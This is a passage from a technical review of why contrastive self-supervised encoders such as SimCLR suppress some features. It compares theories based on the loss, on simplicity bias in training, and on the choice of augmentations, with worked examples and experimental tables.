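If an encoder can reach the minimum loss with or without shape, a lower loss does not guarantee a better shape readout. Robinson and colleagues suspected that a lower loss might even accompany a worse readout. They trained 33 ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature with SimCLR, omitting colour distortion so that colour remained usable. They trained another seven on STL-digits, in which copies of one MNIST digit are placed over a photograph from STL10, a dataset with ten object classes. The encoders differed in their training temperature or in how strongly training favoured hard negatives, the negatives whose representations are most similar to the anchor's. To make the losses comparable, they recomputed all of them at τ = 0.5.

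Encoders with lower loss had better readouts for colour and digits, but worse readouts for shape, texture and STL10 objects. Wang and Isola had associated lower loss with better performance on later tasks, but in these experiments that held for only some tasks. In the STL-digits runs with the easiest negatives, the object readout was worse after training than it had been with random weights.

These correlations are hard to interpret because the encoders were trained at different temperatures. They are ranked by the loss at τ = 0.5, so an encoder trained at a much lower temperature optimised a different loss and would probably rank worse whatever features it had learned. Temperature also affects which features an encoder learns, so it could produce the whole pattern even if lowering a given loss further did not harm the learning of shape. The STL-digits result also rests on only seven encoders,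 with one run per setting. The experiment does show that the loss is a poor guide for choosing among encoders when the later task depends on shape or object class, but it is weaker evidence that minimising the loss more thoroughly makes suppression worse.

### When positives and negatives share a feature

Proposition 1 applies to negatives chosen at random. In Proposition 2, Robinson and colleagues assume that the anchor, the positive and all the negatives agree on some set of features S. The shared value can change between comparisons. For example, one batch may contain only triangles and the next only squares. They prove that every encoder that minimises the loss then suppresses S.

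In a batch of triangles, shape can't help to identify the positive, so the loss is an ordinary contrastive loss on the remaining features. It reaches its minimum only if the triangles cover the sphere evenly. The same is true of every other shape in its own batches, so at the minimum all shapes have the same distribution on the sphere, which is the definition of suppression. This step again needs the assumption of uniform features, which guarantees that some encoder can spread out every shape at once.

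An optimal encoder's output may still depend on shape, as it does for the earlier encoder that adds an image's colour and shape numbers, but nobody could recover the shape from that output alone.

Proposition 2 concerns every minimiser, whereas Proposition 1 concerns only some of them, so here the loss does determine the outcome. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates Proposition 2 under the heading that the uniformity loss causes feature suppression. But the result applies only when the positive and all the negatives have the same value of the feature. Ordinary training never meets this condition exactly, because random negatives differ from the anchor in many ways. Hard negatives come closer to meeting it. If an encoder relies on colour, the negatives it represents as most similar to the anchor will mostly have the anchor's colour.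 Giving these negatives more weight pushes the encoder to pick up shape or texture, but it also brings training closer to the case in which colour is suppressed. Robinson and colleagues observed this trade-off on Trifeature, where harder negatives improved the readouts for shape and texture and worsened the one for colour.

### Points where training gets stuck

Li and colleagues consider an encoder whose embedding is too small to keep all the information about its input, with fewer than 100 numbers in their example for images. Adding zeros to the end of each embedding from the best encoder of that size, so that (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), doesn't change the similarities or the loss. They prove that it changes the gradient only by adding zeros in the new positions. The gradient was zero at the best small embedding, so it is also zero at the padded one. Gradient descent would stop if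 it landed exactly there, even though the larger embedding has room for features that the encoder has dropped.

They add that the loss at such a point is close to the lowest possible loss, which barely changes above about 200 dimensions. Moving away from that point would then lower the loss very little.

The proof is weaker than the paper's summary of it. The summary describes many local minima, but the proof shows only that the padded solution is either a local minimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. In the simplest case, it is a saddle point. Suppose the embeddings are spread evenly around a circle, which becomes the equator of a sphere when a dimension is added. If a random half of the images move slightly north and the other half slightly south, with the two views of each image kept together, images that were close neighbours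 end up farther apart on average, and the loss falls. The same move lowers the loss when a dimension is added to an evenly covered sphere of any dimension.

Their result also assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the small-embedding optimum (a positive definite Hessian). This can't be true for embeddings on a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, because rotating all of them together leaves every similarity unchanged. A weaker assumption, that the loss rises in at least one direction, would be enough to rule out a local maximum, but the saddle points still wouldn't be minima.

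Saddle points can still slow training down. The gradient is zero on the equator and tiny just beside it, and a real network has to find weights that move the images apart, which is harder than moving them one by one. How much further the encoder can lower the loss depends on the temperature. For evenly spread embeddings, going from 100 to 200 dimensions lowers the best possible loss by about 0.01 at τ = 0.5 and by about 0.25 at τ = 0.1. So the claim that little is left to gain is convincing at high temperatures but less so at low ones.

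Li and colleagues found that doubling SimCLR's feature dimensions from 512 to 1,024 barely changed its accuracy on Colorful-Moving-MNIST. Digit accuracy went from 16.0% to 15.8%, and accuracy on the background objects went from 48.4% to 48.6%. They read this as support for their analysis, since extra dimensions don't remove the points where training can stall. But saturation predicts the same result, because extra dimensions don't make the batch larger. Xue and colleagues, working from a different theory, recommend larger embeddings as a remedy, and the null result counts somewhat against that recommendation.

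### Whether better optimisation would help

Xue and colleagues point out that the last two accounts conflict. Li and colleagues treat suppression as a failure to minimise the loss, whereas Robinson and colleagues show that minimising it completely may not help. If Li and colleagues are right, an optimiser that got past the saddle points would recover the missing features and slightly lower the loss. Under Proposition 1, further optimisation may not recover them, because the suppressing encoder is already at the minimum.

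Saturation falls between the two. Learning the objects would still lower the loss, so a perfect optimiser would learn them, but the reduction may be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between batches.

Which account applies probably depends on the data. With 30 added bits, almost all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have their own code. An encoder could spread the images over the sphere by code alone and come very close to the minimum of the training loss, much as in Proposition 1. With five added bits, or with Trifeature's ten colours, the same strategy leaves the loss measurably above its minimum, so better optimisation should in principle help. The correlations on Trifeature seem to count against this, since shape readout was worse at lower loss, but those encoders were trained with different temperatures and different negatives. A fairer test would keep both fixed,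 drive the loss lower and see whether shape readout improves.

Results from BYOL are a problem for all three arguments. BYOL uses no negatives, so it has no uniformity term to saturate and no InfoNCE minimum to reach or miss. In Li and colleagues' tests on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, BYOL reached 15.5% accuracy on digits and 49.0% on background objects, close to SimCLR's 14.9% and 47.3%. A network trained on digit labels reached 96.1% on digits. Chen and colleagues also report that BYOL suppressed features in preliminary runs on RandBit.

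A looser version of the argument from Proposition 1 does cover BYOL. Its training also makes two views of an image agree, and any feature that the views share is enough to achieve this. This explains why BYOL can leave out the digit, but not why it learns the background object instead, as SimCLR does.

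## The view that training prefers the easiest features

Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that an encoder can reach the same minimum loss whether it keeps shape or drops it. Xue and colleagues argue that the outcome then depends on gradient descent, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit equally well (simplicity bias). On this view, an encoder can lose a harder feature even when keeping it would not raise the loss.

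### A loss that values all features equally

Xue and colleagues prove their results for a simple model. Each input is a sum of a few features and some noise, and each feature has its own direction in the input space. The first feature is the class (say, dog or cat) and the second is a subclass (fluffy or not). The rest are irrelevant features, such as a background of grass or forest, and each input has only one of them. Augmentation keeps the features and replaces the noise with a new random sample. The linear encoder multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias, to each of its p outputs. There is no projection head, so the output is both the embedding and the representation.

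In place of InfoNCE they use the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^{\top} f(x^{-}))^2\big]$$

The first term rewards similarity between positive pairs. The second penalises random pairs for being similar or opposite, so it is lowest when their embeddings are at right angles. The loss has no temperature, and embeddings can have any norm.

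Suppose one of the encoder's outputs is a single feature with variance λ, multiplied by a weight w. If we ignore the noise, both views have the same feature value, so the first term contributes −2w²λ. The second contributes w⁴λ². Their sum is lowest when w²λ = 1, where it equals −1 for any λ. Every feature therefore lowers the loss by the same amount, and an encoder with p outputs can reach the minimum of −p with any p features.

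The features do need different weights. At the minimum, w² = 1/λ, so a feature with low variance needs a large weight. Xue and colleagues take the *minimum-norm minimiser* as the simplest solution. Among the encoders that minimise the loss, it has the smallest sum of squared weights, including biases. It fills its p outputs with the features of highest variance.

Their Theorem 5.1 states this precisely. Let K be the number of features and $\lambda_k$ the variance of feature k, and write down the list

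$$1,\; \lambda_1,\; \lambda_2,\; \ldots,\; \lambda_K$$

The 1 stands for the bias, because a constant output lowers the spectral loss as much as a feature does. The other entries are the variances of the class, the subclass and the irrelevant features, in that order. For the class and the subclass, the variance is the square of the feature's strength (the size of its values). For an irrelevant feature, that square is divided by K − 2, because each input has only one of the K − 2 irrelevant features. Suppose p is no larger than K and the class entry, $\lambda_1$, is not among the p largest. Then, with high probability, some encoder that minimises the loss keeps the class feature, but the minimum-norm minimiser gives it a weight of zero.

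In an example with K = p = 4, the class variance is 0.64, the subclass variance is 1 and the first irrelevant feature has variance 0.9. The bias and the last irrelevant feature bring the number of entries to five, but there are only four outputs. The table compares two encoders, both with a loss of −4.

| Encoder | Sum of squared weights, last variance 0.5 | Sum of squared weights, last variance 0.7 |
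|---|---|---|
| Keeps the class, drops the last feature | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Drops the class, keeps the last feature | 5.11 | 4.54 |

When the last feature has a variance of 0.5, the minimum-norm solution keeps the class feature. At a variance of 0.7, it drops the class feature, although that feature hasn't changed and dropping it reduces the sum by only about 3%. With a fifth output, the encoder could keep both features.

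### Whether gradient descent finds the smallest solution

The theorem describes the minimum-norm minimiser, and Xue and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent finds it. But they did train the linear model to convergence in a simulation with a class variance of 0.64. The encoder lost the class feature once the variance of the competing irrelevant feature exceeded 0.64. When the two variances were equal, the outcome differed between runs.

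They acknowledge that the general question is open. Their loss can be rewritten as a matrix factorisation problem, and researchers disagree about which solutions gradient descent tends to find in such problems. Some have evidence that it finds solutions with small norms under certain conditions, while others think low rank describes the solutions better.

The ranking by variance may come from differences in learning speed. While the weights are tiny, the squared term of the loss has little effect, and the weight on each feature grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's variance. High-variance features therefore fill the available outputs first. Once the outputs are full, the loss is at its minimum, so gradient descent does not replace these features with others.

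This process gives the same ranking as the theorem, but a less abrupt cut-off. A calculation that is not in the paper shows the difference. It uses one output and two features with variances 0.7 and 0.64, leaves out the noise, and starts both features at a thousandth of the size that either would reach alone. With very small training steps, about 76% of the final output's variance comes from the stronger feature and 24% from the weaker one, whereas the minimum-norm solution would contain only the stronger feature. If the stronger feature has twice the variance of the weaker one, the weaker one's share falls to about 0.1%. So in this simple case gradient descent doesn't find the minimum-norm solution, although it comes close when the variances are far apart.

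A gradual cut-off fits the experiments better than an abrupt one. In MultiDigits, SimCLR lost the small digit gradually, over a range of sizes of the other digit. A larger digit also covers more pixels, which plausibly gives it more variance. The bits in RandBit plausibly have high variance too, because changing one bit changes every pixel in a channel.

However, variance is a limited measure of how easy a feature is, because it depends on the units of the input. Doubling the strength of the class feature in the worked example would raise its variance to 2.56 and prevent its suppression, without adding any information. It's also unclear what the variance of "dog" would be in a photograph, since no single direction in pixel space separates dogs from cats. Xue and colleagues suggest that their model resembles the outputs of a network's intermediate layers, where features are more explicit.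 But those layers change during training, so the variances would change too.

### Growth rates in a nonlinear network

*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) follows training step by step in a network with one hidden layer. The inputs combine sparse features, each present in only a few inputs, with dense noise that affects every coordinate and is much larger overall. Later tasks depend only on the sparse features.

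If the positive is an exact copy of the anchor, the network learns the noise. Weights on the noise and on the sparse features grow at about the same rate, but the noise occupies far more directions, so it makes up nearly all of the representation and a linear readout for the sparse features fails. The contrastive loss still falls close to zero because each input has its own noise pattern, which the network can use to tell inputs apart.

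Wen and Li then add an augmentation that puts a random half of the input's coordinates in one view and the other half in the second. The noise in one half says nothing about the noise in the other. A sparse feature is spread over many coordinates, so it can be recognised in both views. Training now goes through three stages:

1. Weights on the sparse features grow exponentially as a group, while those on the noise barely change.
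2. Individual neurons specialise. A neuron that happened to start with an unusually large weight on one feature comes to respond mainly to that feature.
3. The push from the negatives grows until it balances the pull from the positives, and the network settles with some neurons devoted to each sparse feature.

In the first stage, a feature's growth rate is proportional to its average squared value, as in the linear model. This suggests that the link between variance and learning speed extends beyond linear encoders, at least early in training. However, Wen and Li give all the sparse features the same frequency and strength, so none has an initial advantage. Their proof shows that useful features overtake noise, but it provides little evidence about whether an easy useful feature suppresses a harder one. They also raise the neurons' activation thresholds by hand to simplify the proof, although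 they report that the thresholds rise without intervention on synthetic data.

### When a larger embedding does not help

Theorem 5.1 suggests, as a remedy, giving the encoder more outputs than there are features competing for them. Xue and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 describes a case where this fails. There are so many possible irrelevant features that almost certainly no two training images share one. Augmentation preserves these features, slightly changes the class feature, and only weakly alters the noise. The minimum-norm minimiser then gives the class feature no weight, however many outputs the encoder has.

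In this setting, an encoder can solve the training task perfectly using only the irrelevant features. It places the embeddings of different training images at right angles and keeps the embeddings of all views of an image together. Xue and colleagues give the example of Colorful-Moving-MNIST, where the background objects are varied and keep their colours if augmentation doesn't distort colour.

This result does not require simplicity bias. If a linear encoder gave the class feature any weight, the small changes made by augmentation would reach the output, and views of the same image would no longer match exactly. Given enough outputs, every linear encoder that minimises the training loss must therefore ignore the class feature, whatever the size of its weights. Theorem 5.4 is better evidence for the influence of augmentation than for a preference built into gradient descent.

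A nonlinear network could instead round the slightly altered class value back to "dog" or "cat", which would keep the feature without separating the views. The loss then permits the network to either keep or suppress the feature, as in Proposition 1, and the outcome again depends on which solution training tends to find.

### Experiments with wider networks

To test whether a larger representation reduces suppression, Xue and colleagues added two random bits to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained ResNet-18 encoders of different widths, with wider encoders producing larger representations. The table gives linear readout accuracy (%) for the ten object classes and for two broader groups, animals and vehicles. The paper appears to swap its names for these two tasks, because the 34.4% it lists under the two-group task would be well below chance.

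| Encoder | Outputs of last block | Ten classes | Animal or vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 4 | 32 | 34.4 | 86.7 |
| Width 4, last block 16 times wider | 512 | 58.1 | 94.1 |
| Width 64 | 512 | 72.0 | 96.8 |
| Width 128 | 1,024 | 76.7 | 97.7 |

Accuracy on ten classes more than doubled from the narrowest encoder to the widest. On CIFAR-100, with one added bit, the same increase in width raised accuracy from 11.7% to 38.5%.

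Widening a whole network also makes it more capable in general, so the second row, where only the last block is wider, is the more useful comparison. Accuracy still rises by almost 24 points, nearly two thirds of the gain from widening every block to reach the same 512 outputs. Even this change adds computing power to the last block as well as outputs.

The comparison also lacks encoders of the same widths trained without the added bits. A very narrow ResNet might do badly on CIFAR-10 anyway, and theory gives a reason to suspect this. Two bits have only four combinations, so under the spectral loss, functions of the bits, including a constant, can fill at most four independent outputs, while the narrowest encoder has 32. If the classes didn't fit into the other 28, either other features of the photographs filled those outputs or the network was too small to recognise the objects. The experiment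 shows that wider encoders lose less, but it doesn't show that the bits caused the loss in the narrow one.

Xue and colleagues also trained five-layer convolutional networks on MNIST digits with different numbers of random bits. At a given embedding size, adding bits worsened suppression. Larger embeddings generally reduced it, but not with 15 bits. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 codes for 60,000 training images, so an image shares its code with fewer than two others on average. This is close to the case in Theorem 5.4, where each image has its own irrelevant feature.

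They give the same explanation for Li and colleagues' failure to improve digit accuracy with a larger embedding, since the backgrounds in Colorful-Moving-MNIST are also highly varied. This removes the apparent contradiction with their recommendation, but it makes the theory harder to test on new data, because Theorem 5.1 applies if enlarging the embedding helps and Theorem 5.4 may apply if it doesn't. To predict the result, a researcher would need to know how many distinct irrelevant features the data contain and how well each survives augmentation.

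### Features that are learned and then lost

Xue and colleagues found a clearer effect of training in supervised contrastive learning, where any two images with the same label count as a positive pair. Networks trained this way can undergo *class collapse*, in which the subclasses within a class become indistinguishable. Unlike in complete collapse, the classes themselves remain distinguishable.

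The supervised loss reaches its minimum only if all training images of a class have the same embedding, but the embeddings of new images in that class can differ. Xue and colleagues prove that some encoders that minimise the loss separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly, while the one with the minimum norm can't separate them at all when the subclass feature averages zero.

They also prove that gradient descent can learn a subclass feature early in training if the feature's average is far enough from zero. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only labels for 20 broad classes, and used a linear readout to measure how well the network distinguished the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes never declined. Accuracy on some finer classes reached around 80% before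 the decline.

They sketch an explanation based on two parts of the gradient. One part pulls the weights towards whatever the class averages contain, including the average of the subclass feature. The other opposes features that vary across all images, but is negligible until the weights have grown. In their simulation, the subclass feature began to fade almost exactly when the two parts became equal in size. They have not proved that the second part makes the feature fade.

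This is good evidence that a network can discard a feature it has already learned. It is weaker evidence about ordinary contrastive learning, because the supervised loss explicitly trains the network to merge the subclasses of its training images. The unsupervised loss treats two different dogs as negatives, so it creates no comparable pressure to remove the differences between them.

### Same loss, different features

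Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that the loss and the augmentations alone cannot fully explain why contrastive learning works as well as it does, and that the architecture and training method also matter.

Their simplest example uses inputs made of many numbers, each +1 or −1, with a label that depends on the first few. Augmentation leaves those few alone and multiplies all the others by one random factor between 0 and 1. This changes only the irrelevant numbers, as an ideal augmentation would, but it preserves their signs, so an encoder can still recover the complete original input from any view.

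| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to keep the label | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed to lose the label | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The two constructed encoders have the same loss, but one predicts the label perfectly and the other does no better than chance. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and by far the best accuracy.

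The spectral loss helps explain the linear encoder's success. An output devoted to an undisturbed number can lower this loss by 1. For a shrunken number, a linear encoder can lower it by only about 0.56, because the number's size differs between views. A nonlinear network can take the shrunken number's sign, which is the same in both views, and lower the loss by the full 1. The linear encoder therefore learns the undisturbed numbers, which determine the label.

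Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, is a fairly direct test of whether a preference for small weights selects features. It barely changed the two-layer network's loss but raised accuracy by about 15 points, though results varied by four or five points. The preference helped here because the useful numbers also have the highest variance after augmentation, so the network can use them with smaller weights. In Xue and colleagues' worked example, the useful feature has the lower variance, and the same preference removes it.

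Saunshi and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is common. They assume that no two inputs can produce the same augmented view, and that the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of inputs. For any encoder, one can shuffle the outputs between inputs, so that all views of a dog receive the embedding that belonged to a truck. Because the loss depends only on which views come from the same input, some shuffle reduces label accuracy to nearly chance without increasing the loss. Unlike Proposition 1, this argument doesn't need uniformly distributed features or infinitely many negatives.

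A shuffled encoder would have to memorise arbitrary assignments, which an ordinary network is unlikely to do, whereas an encoder that uses only colour is simple. The proof therefore shows that the loss is not enough without a suitable architecture or training process, but it doesn't show that either will favour object class over colour.

The assumption that views don't overlap seems realistic. For each CIFAR-10 class, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 images an augmented view came from. It was right for more than 99.5% of new views of those images. They also altered the training procedure to search for bad solutions and, with the standard SimCLR augmentations, found a slightly modified ResNet that had low contrastive loss but poor accuracy.

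Another CIFAR-10 experiment added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, which identified the image but hardly changed its appearance. A Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer, two architectures that divide an image into patches, reached a much lower loss than a ResNet-18, but their accuracy at recognising objects fell close to chance. The ResNet largely ignored the added pixels and still recognised objects well, although its loss stayed far above the minimum.

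This is strong evidence against explaining suppression by the loss alone, because the networks were trained with the same loss, images and augmentations. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because the networks differed mainly in architecture. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) develop a theory in which a network of limited capacity recovers groupings of the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others.

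Which features are easy to learn also depends on the network. In RandBit, the identifying code fills whole channels, and a ResNet learns the code but not the objects. When the code is a few scattered pixels, the ResNet doesn't use it, but the two patch-based networks rely on it. Ranking features by their variance in the input wouldn't predict this difference.

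## The view that augmentations decide what is learned

Saunshi and colleagues kept the augmentations fixed and got different features by changing the architecture. Changing the augmentations while keeping the architecture fixed can have just as large an effect, and the third explanation for feature suppression is based on this. An encoder can match two views only by what they share, so the choice of augmentations determines what it can learn. If the encoder misses a feature, the cause is probably the views it was given.

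### Colour in SimCLR

Two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours. In the paper that introduced SimCLR, Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two photographs, and the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart. They conjectured that a network trained only on crops uses this shortcut, which is why SimCLR also distorts colour.

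They also tested augmentations one at a time and in pairs. They cropped each image, used the crop unchanged as one view, and augmented it to make the other. With any single augmentation, the network could identify positives almost perfectly, but its representation was poor. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes two of their ImageNet readout accuracies, 18.8% with colour distortion alone and 56.3% with cropping and colour distortion together.

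Chen and colleagues then varied the strength of the colour distortion and trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR and, separately, with labels. AutoAugment, in the last row, is a set of augmentations that an earlier project found by searching for what works best in supervised training.

| Colour distortion | SimCLR readout (%) | Supervised accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
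| Strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Strength 1, with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

Stronger colour distortion raises SimCLR's accuracy by 3.6 points but slightly lowers supervised accuracy, so it doesn't make objects easier to recognise. SimCLR plausibly improves because colour becomes less useful for matching views and the encoder has to use other features.

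The 2025 theory suggests another reason. In its simplified model, adding colour distortion to cropping halves the smallest distance between views of different images of the same class. Two different dogs then look more alike, which may help the encoder group them. Both explanations could be correct, but Saunshi and colleagues' ResNet matched almost every CIFAR-10 view to the right image, which counts somewhat against the second.

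Removing colour can also hurt performance on later tasks that need it. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to images of auroras. Colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the representation worse for clustering and other tasks, so the researchers left it out.

### Views that share only what the task needs

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, turned this kind of trade-off into a general principle. The best views for a task share all the information that the task needs and as little else as possible. For an image $x$ with label $y$, one should choose the views $v_1$ and $v_2$ with the smallest mutual information $I(v_1; v_2)$ that still satisfy

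$$I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

The condition requires each view to reveal as much about the label as the whole image does.

If this is right, accuracy should rise and then fall as the views share less information. Tian and colleagues tested this with pairs of 64 × 64 patches from the same photograph, moving the second patch further away along the diagonal. Readout accuracy peaked at an offset of 128 pixels on both object datasets they tried. They found similar peaks on ImageNet when they varied the strength of colour distortion and the minimum crop size.

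They also prove that views chosen this way lead to the best possible representation if the encoders are sufficient and minimal. An encoder is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information its view shares with the other, and *minimal* if it keeps nothing more. But a sufficient encoder can't suppress a feature that the views share, so the proof assumes that feature suppression doesn't happen.

Their own experiments include encoders that break this assumption. Tian and colleagues created Colorful-Moving-MNIST, which Li and colleagues later used. The first view was a series of video frames, and the second was a single image built to share only chosen factors with a later frame: the digit's class, its position, the background or some combination of these. The table converts their error rates for digits and backgrounds to accuracies.

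| Factors shared by the views | Digit accuracy (%) | Background accuracy (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 83.2 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Background | 11.4 | 48.3 | 16.1 |
| Position | 42.1 | 12.4 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 85.5 | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 11.8 | 46.1 | 16.3 |
| All three | 11.2 | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Supervised | 96.6 | 54.7 | 0.93 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the choice of views affects what is learned. The loss function stayed the same and the first view always contained all three factors, but digit accuracy ranged from 83.2% to about chance depending on what the second view shared with the first.

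The next three rows show that sharing a factor isn't enough for the encoder to learn it. When the views share both the digit and the background, the encoder learns the background but not the digit. When they share position as well as the digit, the position readout doesn't improve. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more information and serves as a shortcut. Their principle still leads to the right fix, which is to stop the views from sharing the background, but it doesn't explain why the encoder learned the background instead of the digit.

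Following the principle also requires some knowledge of the later task. Tian and colleagues trained a network to recolour images so that the two views, one colour channel and the remaining two, shared as little information as possible. When the original images were in a colour format that separates brightness from colour, this lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. Without labels, the network could not distinguish useful shared information from the rest. When they also used 5,000 labelled images to preserve information about object class, accuracy was 87.0%.

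### A model of content and style

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) give a more formal version of the augmentation view in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They assume that continuous hidden variables, or latents, determine each image. The latents split into *content*, which augmentation never changes, and *style*, which it may change. In a rendered scene, for example, an object's shape could be content, while its hue and the brightness of the lighting could be style.

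A positive pair then arises in four steps:

1. Nature draws content values $c$ and style values $s$ from a joint distribution.
2. A function $f$ turns them into the image $x = f(c, s)$.
3. The augmentation picks a random subset of the style variables and gives them new values, which may depend on the old ones. This produces $\tilde s$.
4. The same function turns the altered list into the second view, $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$.

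Only some of the style variables need to change with each augmentation. This is realistic because flipping a picture, for example, doesn't change its colours. Content and style can also be correlated, and content can influence style, as when a hare's fur matches its surroundings. Robinson and colleagues, by contrast, assume independent features in their definition of suppression.

The aim is *block-identifiability*, which means that the encoder's output equals $h(c)$, where $c$ is the content and $h$ is some invertible function. The output then contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else. Since $h$ can mix the content variables and transform them nonlinearly, the encoder doesn't have to represent variables such as shape and size separately.

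### The three theorems

The theorems share three conditions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is also smooth. No two lists of latents give the same image.
- The latents have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere on their space, which is an open region without holes of the kind that would trap a loop.
- Every style variable has a positive chance of belonging to the subset that changes. The new values of that subset have a smooth density that is positive in some neighbourhood of the old values.

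The second and third theorems also cite a fourth condition, but the paper lists only three.

Theorem 4.2 concerns a generative model trained to produce pairs of views. The model must use the same four-step process, satisfy the same conditions and have the correct numbers of content and style latents. If it reproduces the distribution of real pairs exactly, the content it infers from an image block-identifies the true content.

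Theorem 4.3 concerns a smooth, invertible encoder $g$, which can't discard any information. Let $n_c$ be the number of content variables. If $g$ minimises the average squared distance between the first $n_c$ outputs for the two views, those outputs block-identify content. The proof doesn't need negatives, because an invertible encoder can't map everything to one point. The theorem doesn't cover SimCLR, whose encoder isn't invertible.

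Theorem 4.4 drops the invertibility requirement and is the closest to ordinary contrastive learning. The encoder is any smooth function with exactly $n_c$ outputs, each between 0 and 1, that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term measures alignment. The second subtracts the differential entropy $H$, which is larger when the outputs are more spread out. With many negatives, the uniformity term of InfoNCE estimates this entropy, and this links the theorem to SimCLR. Any encoder that minimises the whole expression block-identifies content.

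### Why alignment and entropy recover content

The proof of Theorem 4.4 first constructs an encoder with the lowest possible loss. This encoder recovers the true content values by inverting $f$, then replaces the first value by its rank, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. It replaces the second by its rank among images with the same first value, the third by its rank among images with the same first two, and so on. The outputs are spread evenly over an $n_c$-dimensional unit cube, which gives them the highest entropy possible there, zero. Both views have the same content and so the same output, which makes the alignment term zero too. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, and every other minimiser must also have perfect alignment and an even spread.

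The next step shows that such an encoder's output can't depend on style. Suppose the output changed with the brightness of the lighting at some setting of the latents. Because the encoder and $f$ are smooth, it would also change with brightness at nearby settings. Under the third condition, augmentation has a nonzero chance of changing brightness within this region, so some positive pairs would have different outputs. The alignment term would then be above zero, which contradicts the first step.

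The output therefore depends only on content. To show that it also keeps all the content, the proof uses an earlier result on smooth maps between probability distributions. In the simplest case, with one content variable and one output, the encoder could give two content values the same output only by rising and then falling, or the reverse. A smooth function is flat at the turning point, so outputs would pile up there and would no longer be evenly spread. The encoder must therefore rise or fall throughout, which makes it invertible.

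The alignment term makes the encoder discard style, which augmentation changes. The entropy term makes it keep all the content, because discarding any would leave part of the cube empty or overcrowded. If the conditions held exactly in SimCLR, a perfectly trained encoder wouldn't suppress any feature that augmentation leaves unchanged.

### Tests on simulated data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with five content and five style variables. They trained encoders with InfoNCE, then used nonlinear regression to predict these variables from the encoders' output. The table gives R², the share of variance the regression explains, averaged over three runs.

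| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence among latents | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Also style on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoders kept almost all the content in every setting. A linear regression did nearly as well, with content scores of at least 0.97.

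The researchers give two reasons for the rising style scores, which look like a failure. First, when content influences style, anyone who knows the content can predict part of the style, so even a perfect encoder would score above zero. Second, when the content variables are correlated, fewer than five outputs can hold them, which leaves spare outputs for style, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In further tests, encoders with more than $n_c$ outputs also encoded some style, because this raises entropy, while encoders with fewer than $n_c$ outputs learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content.

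### Tests on rendered scenes

For a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images that each show one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. Ten continuous latents describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. They trained a ResNet-18 with eight outputs, using ordinary augmentations in some runs. In others, they created the second view by changing chosen latents and rendering the scene again, which let them control exactly which latents were content.

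The class column below appears to give accuracy, and guessing among the seven objects would score 0.14. The other columns give R² from a nonlinear regression.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
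| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Hues changed in the scene | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Positions changed in the scene | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

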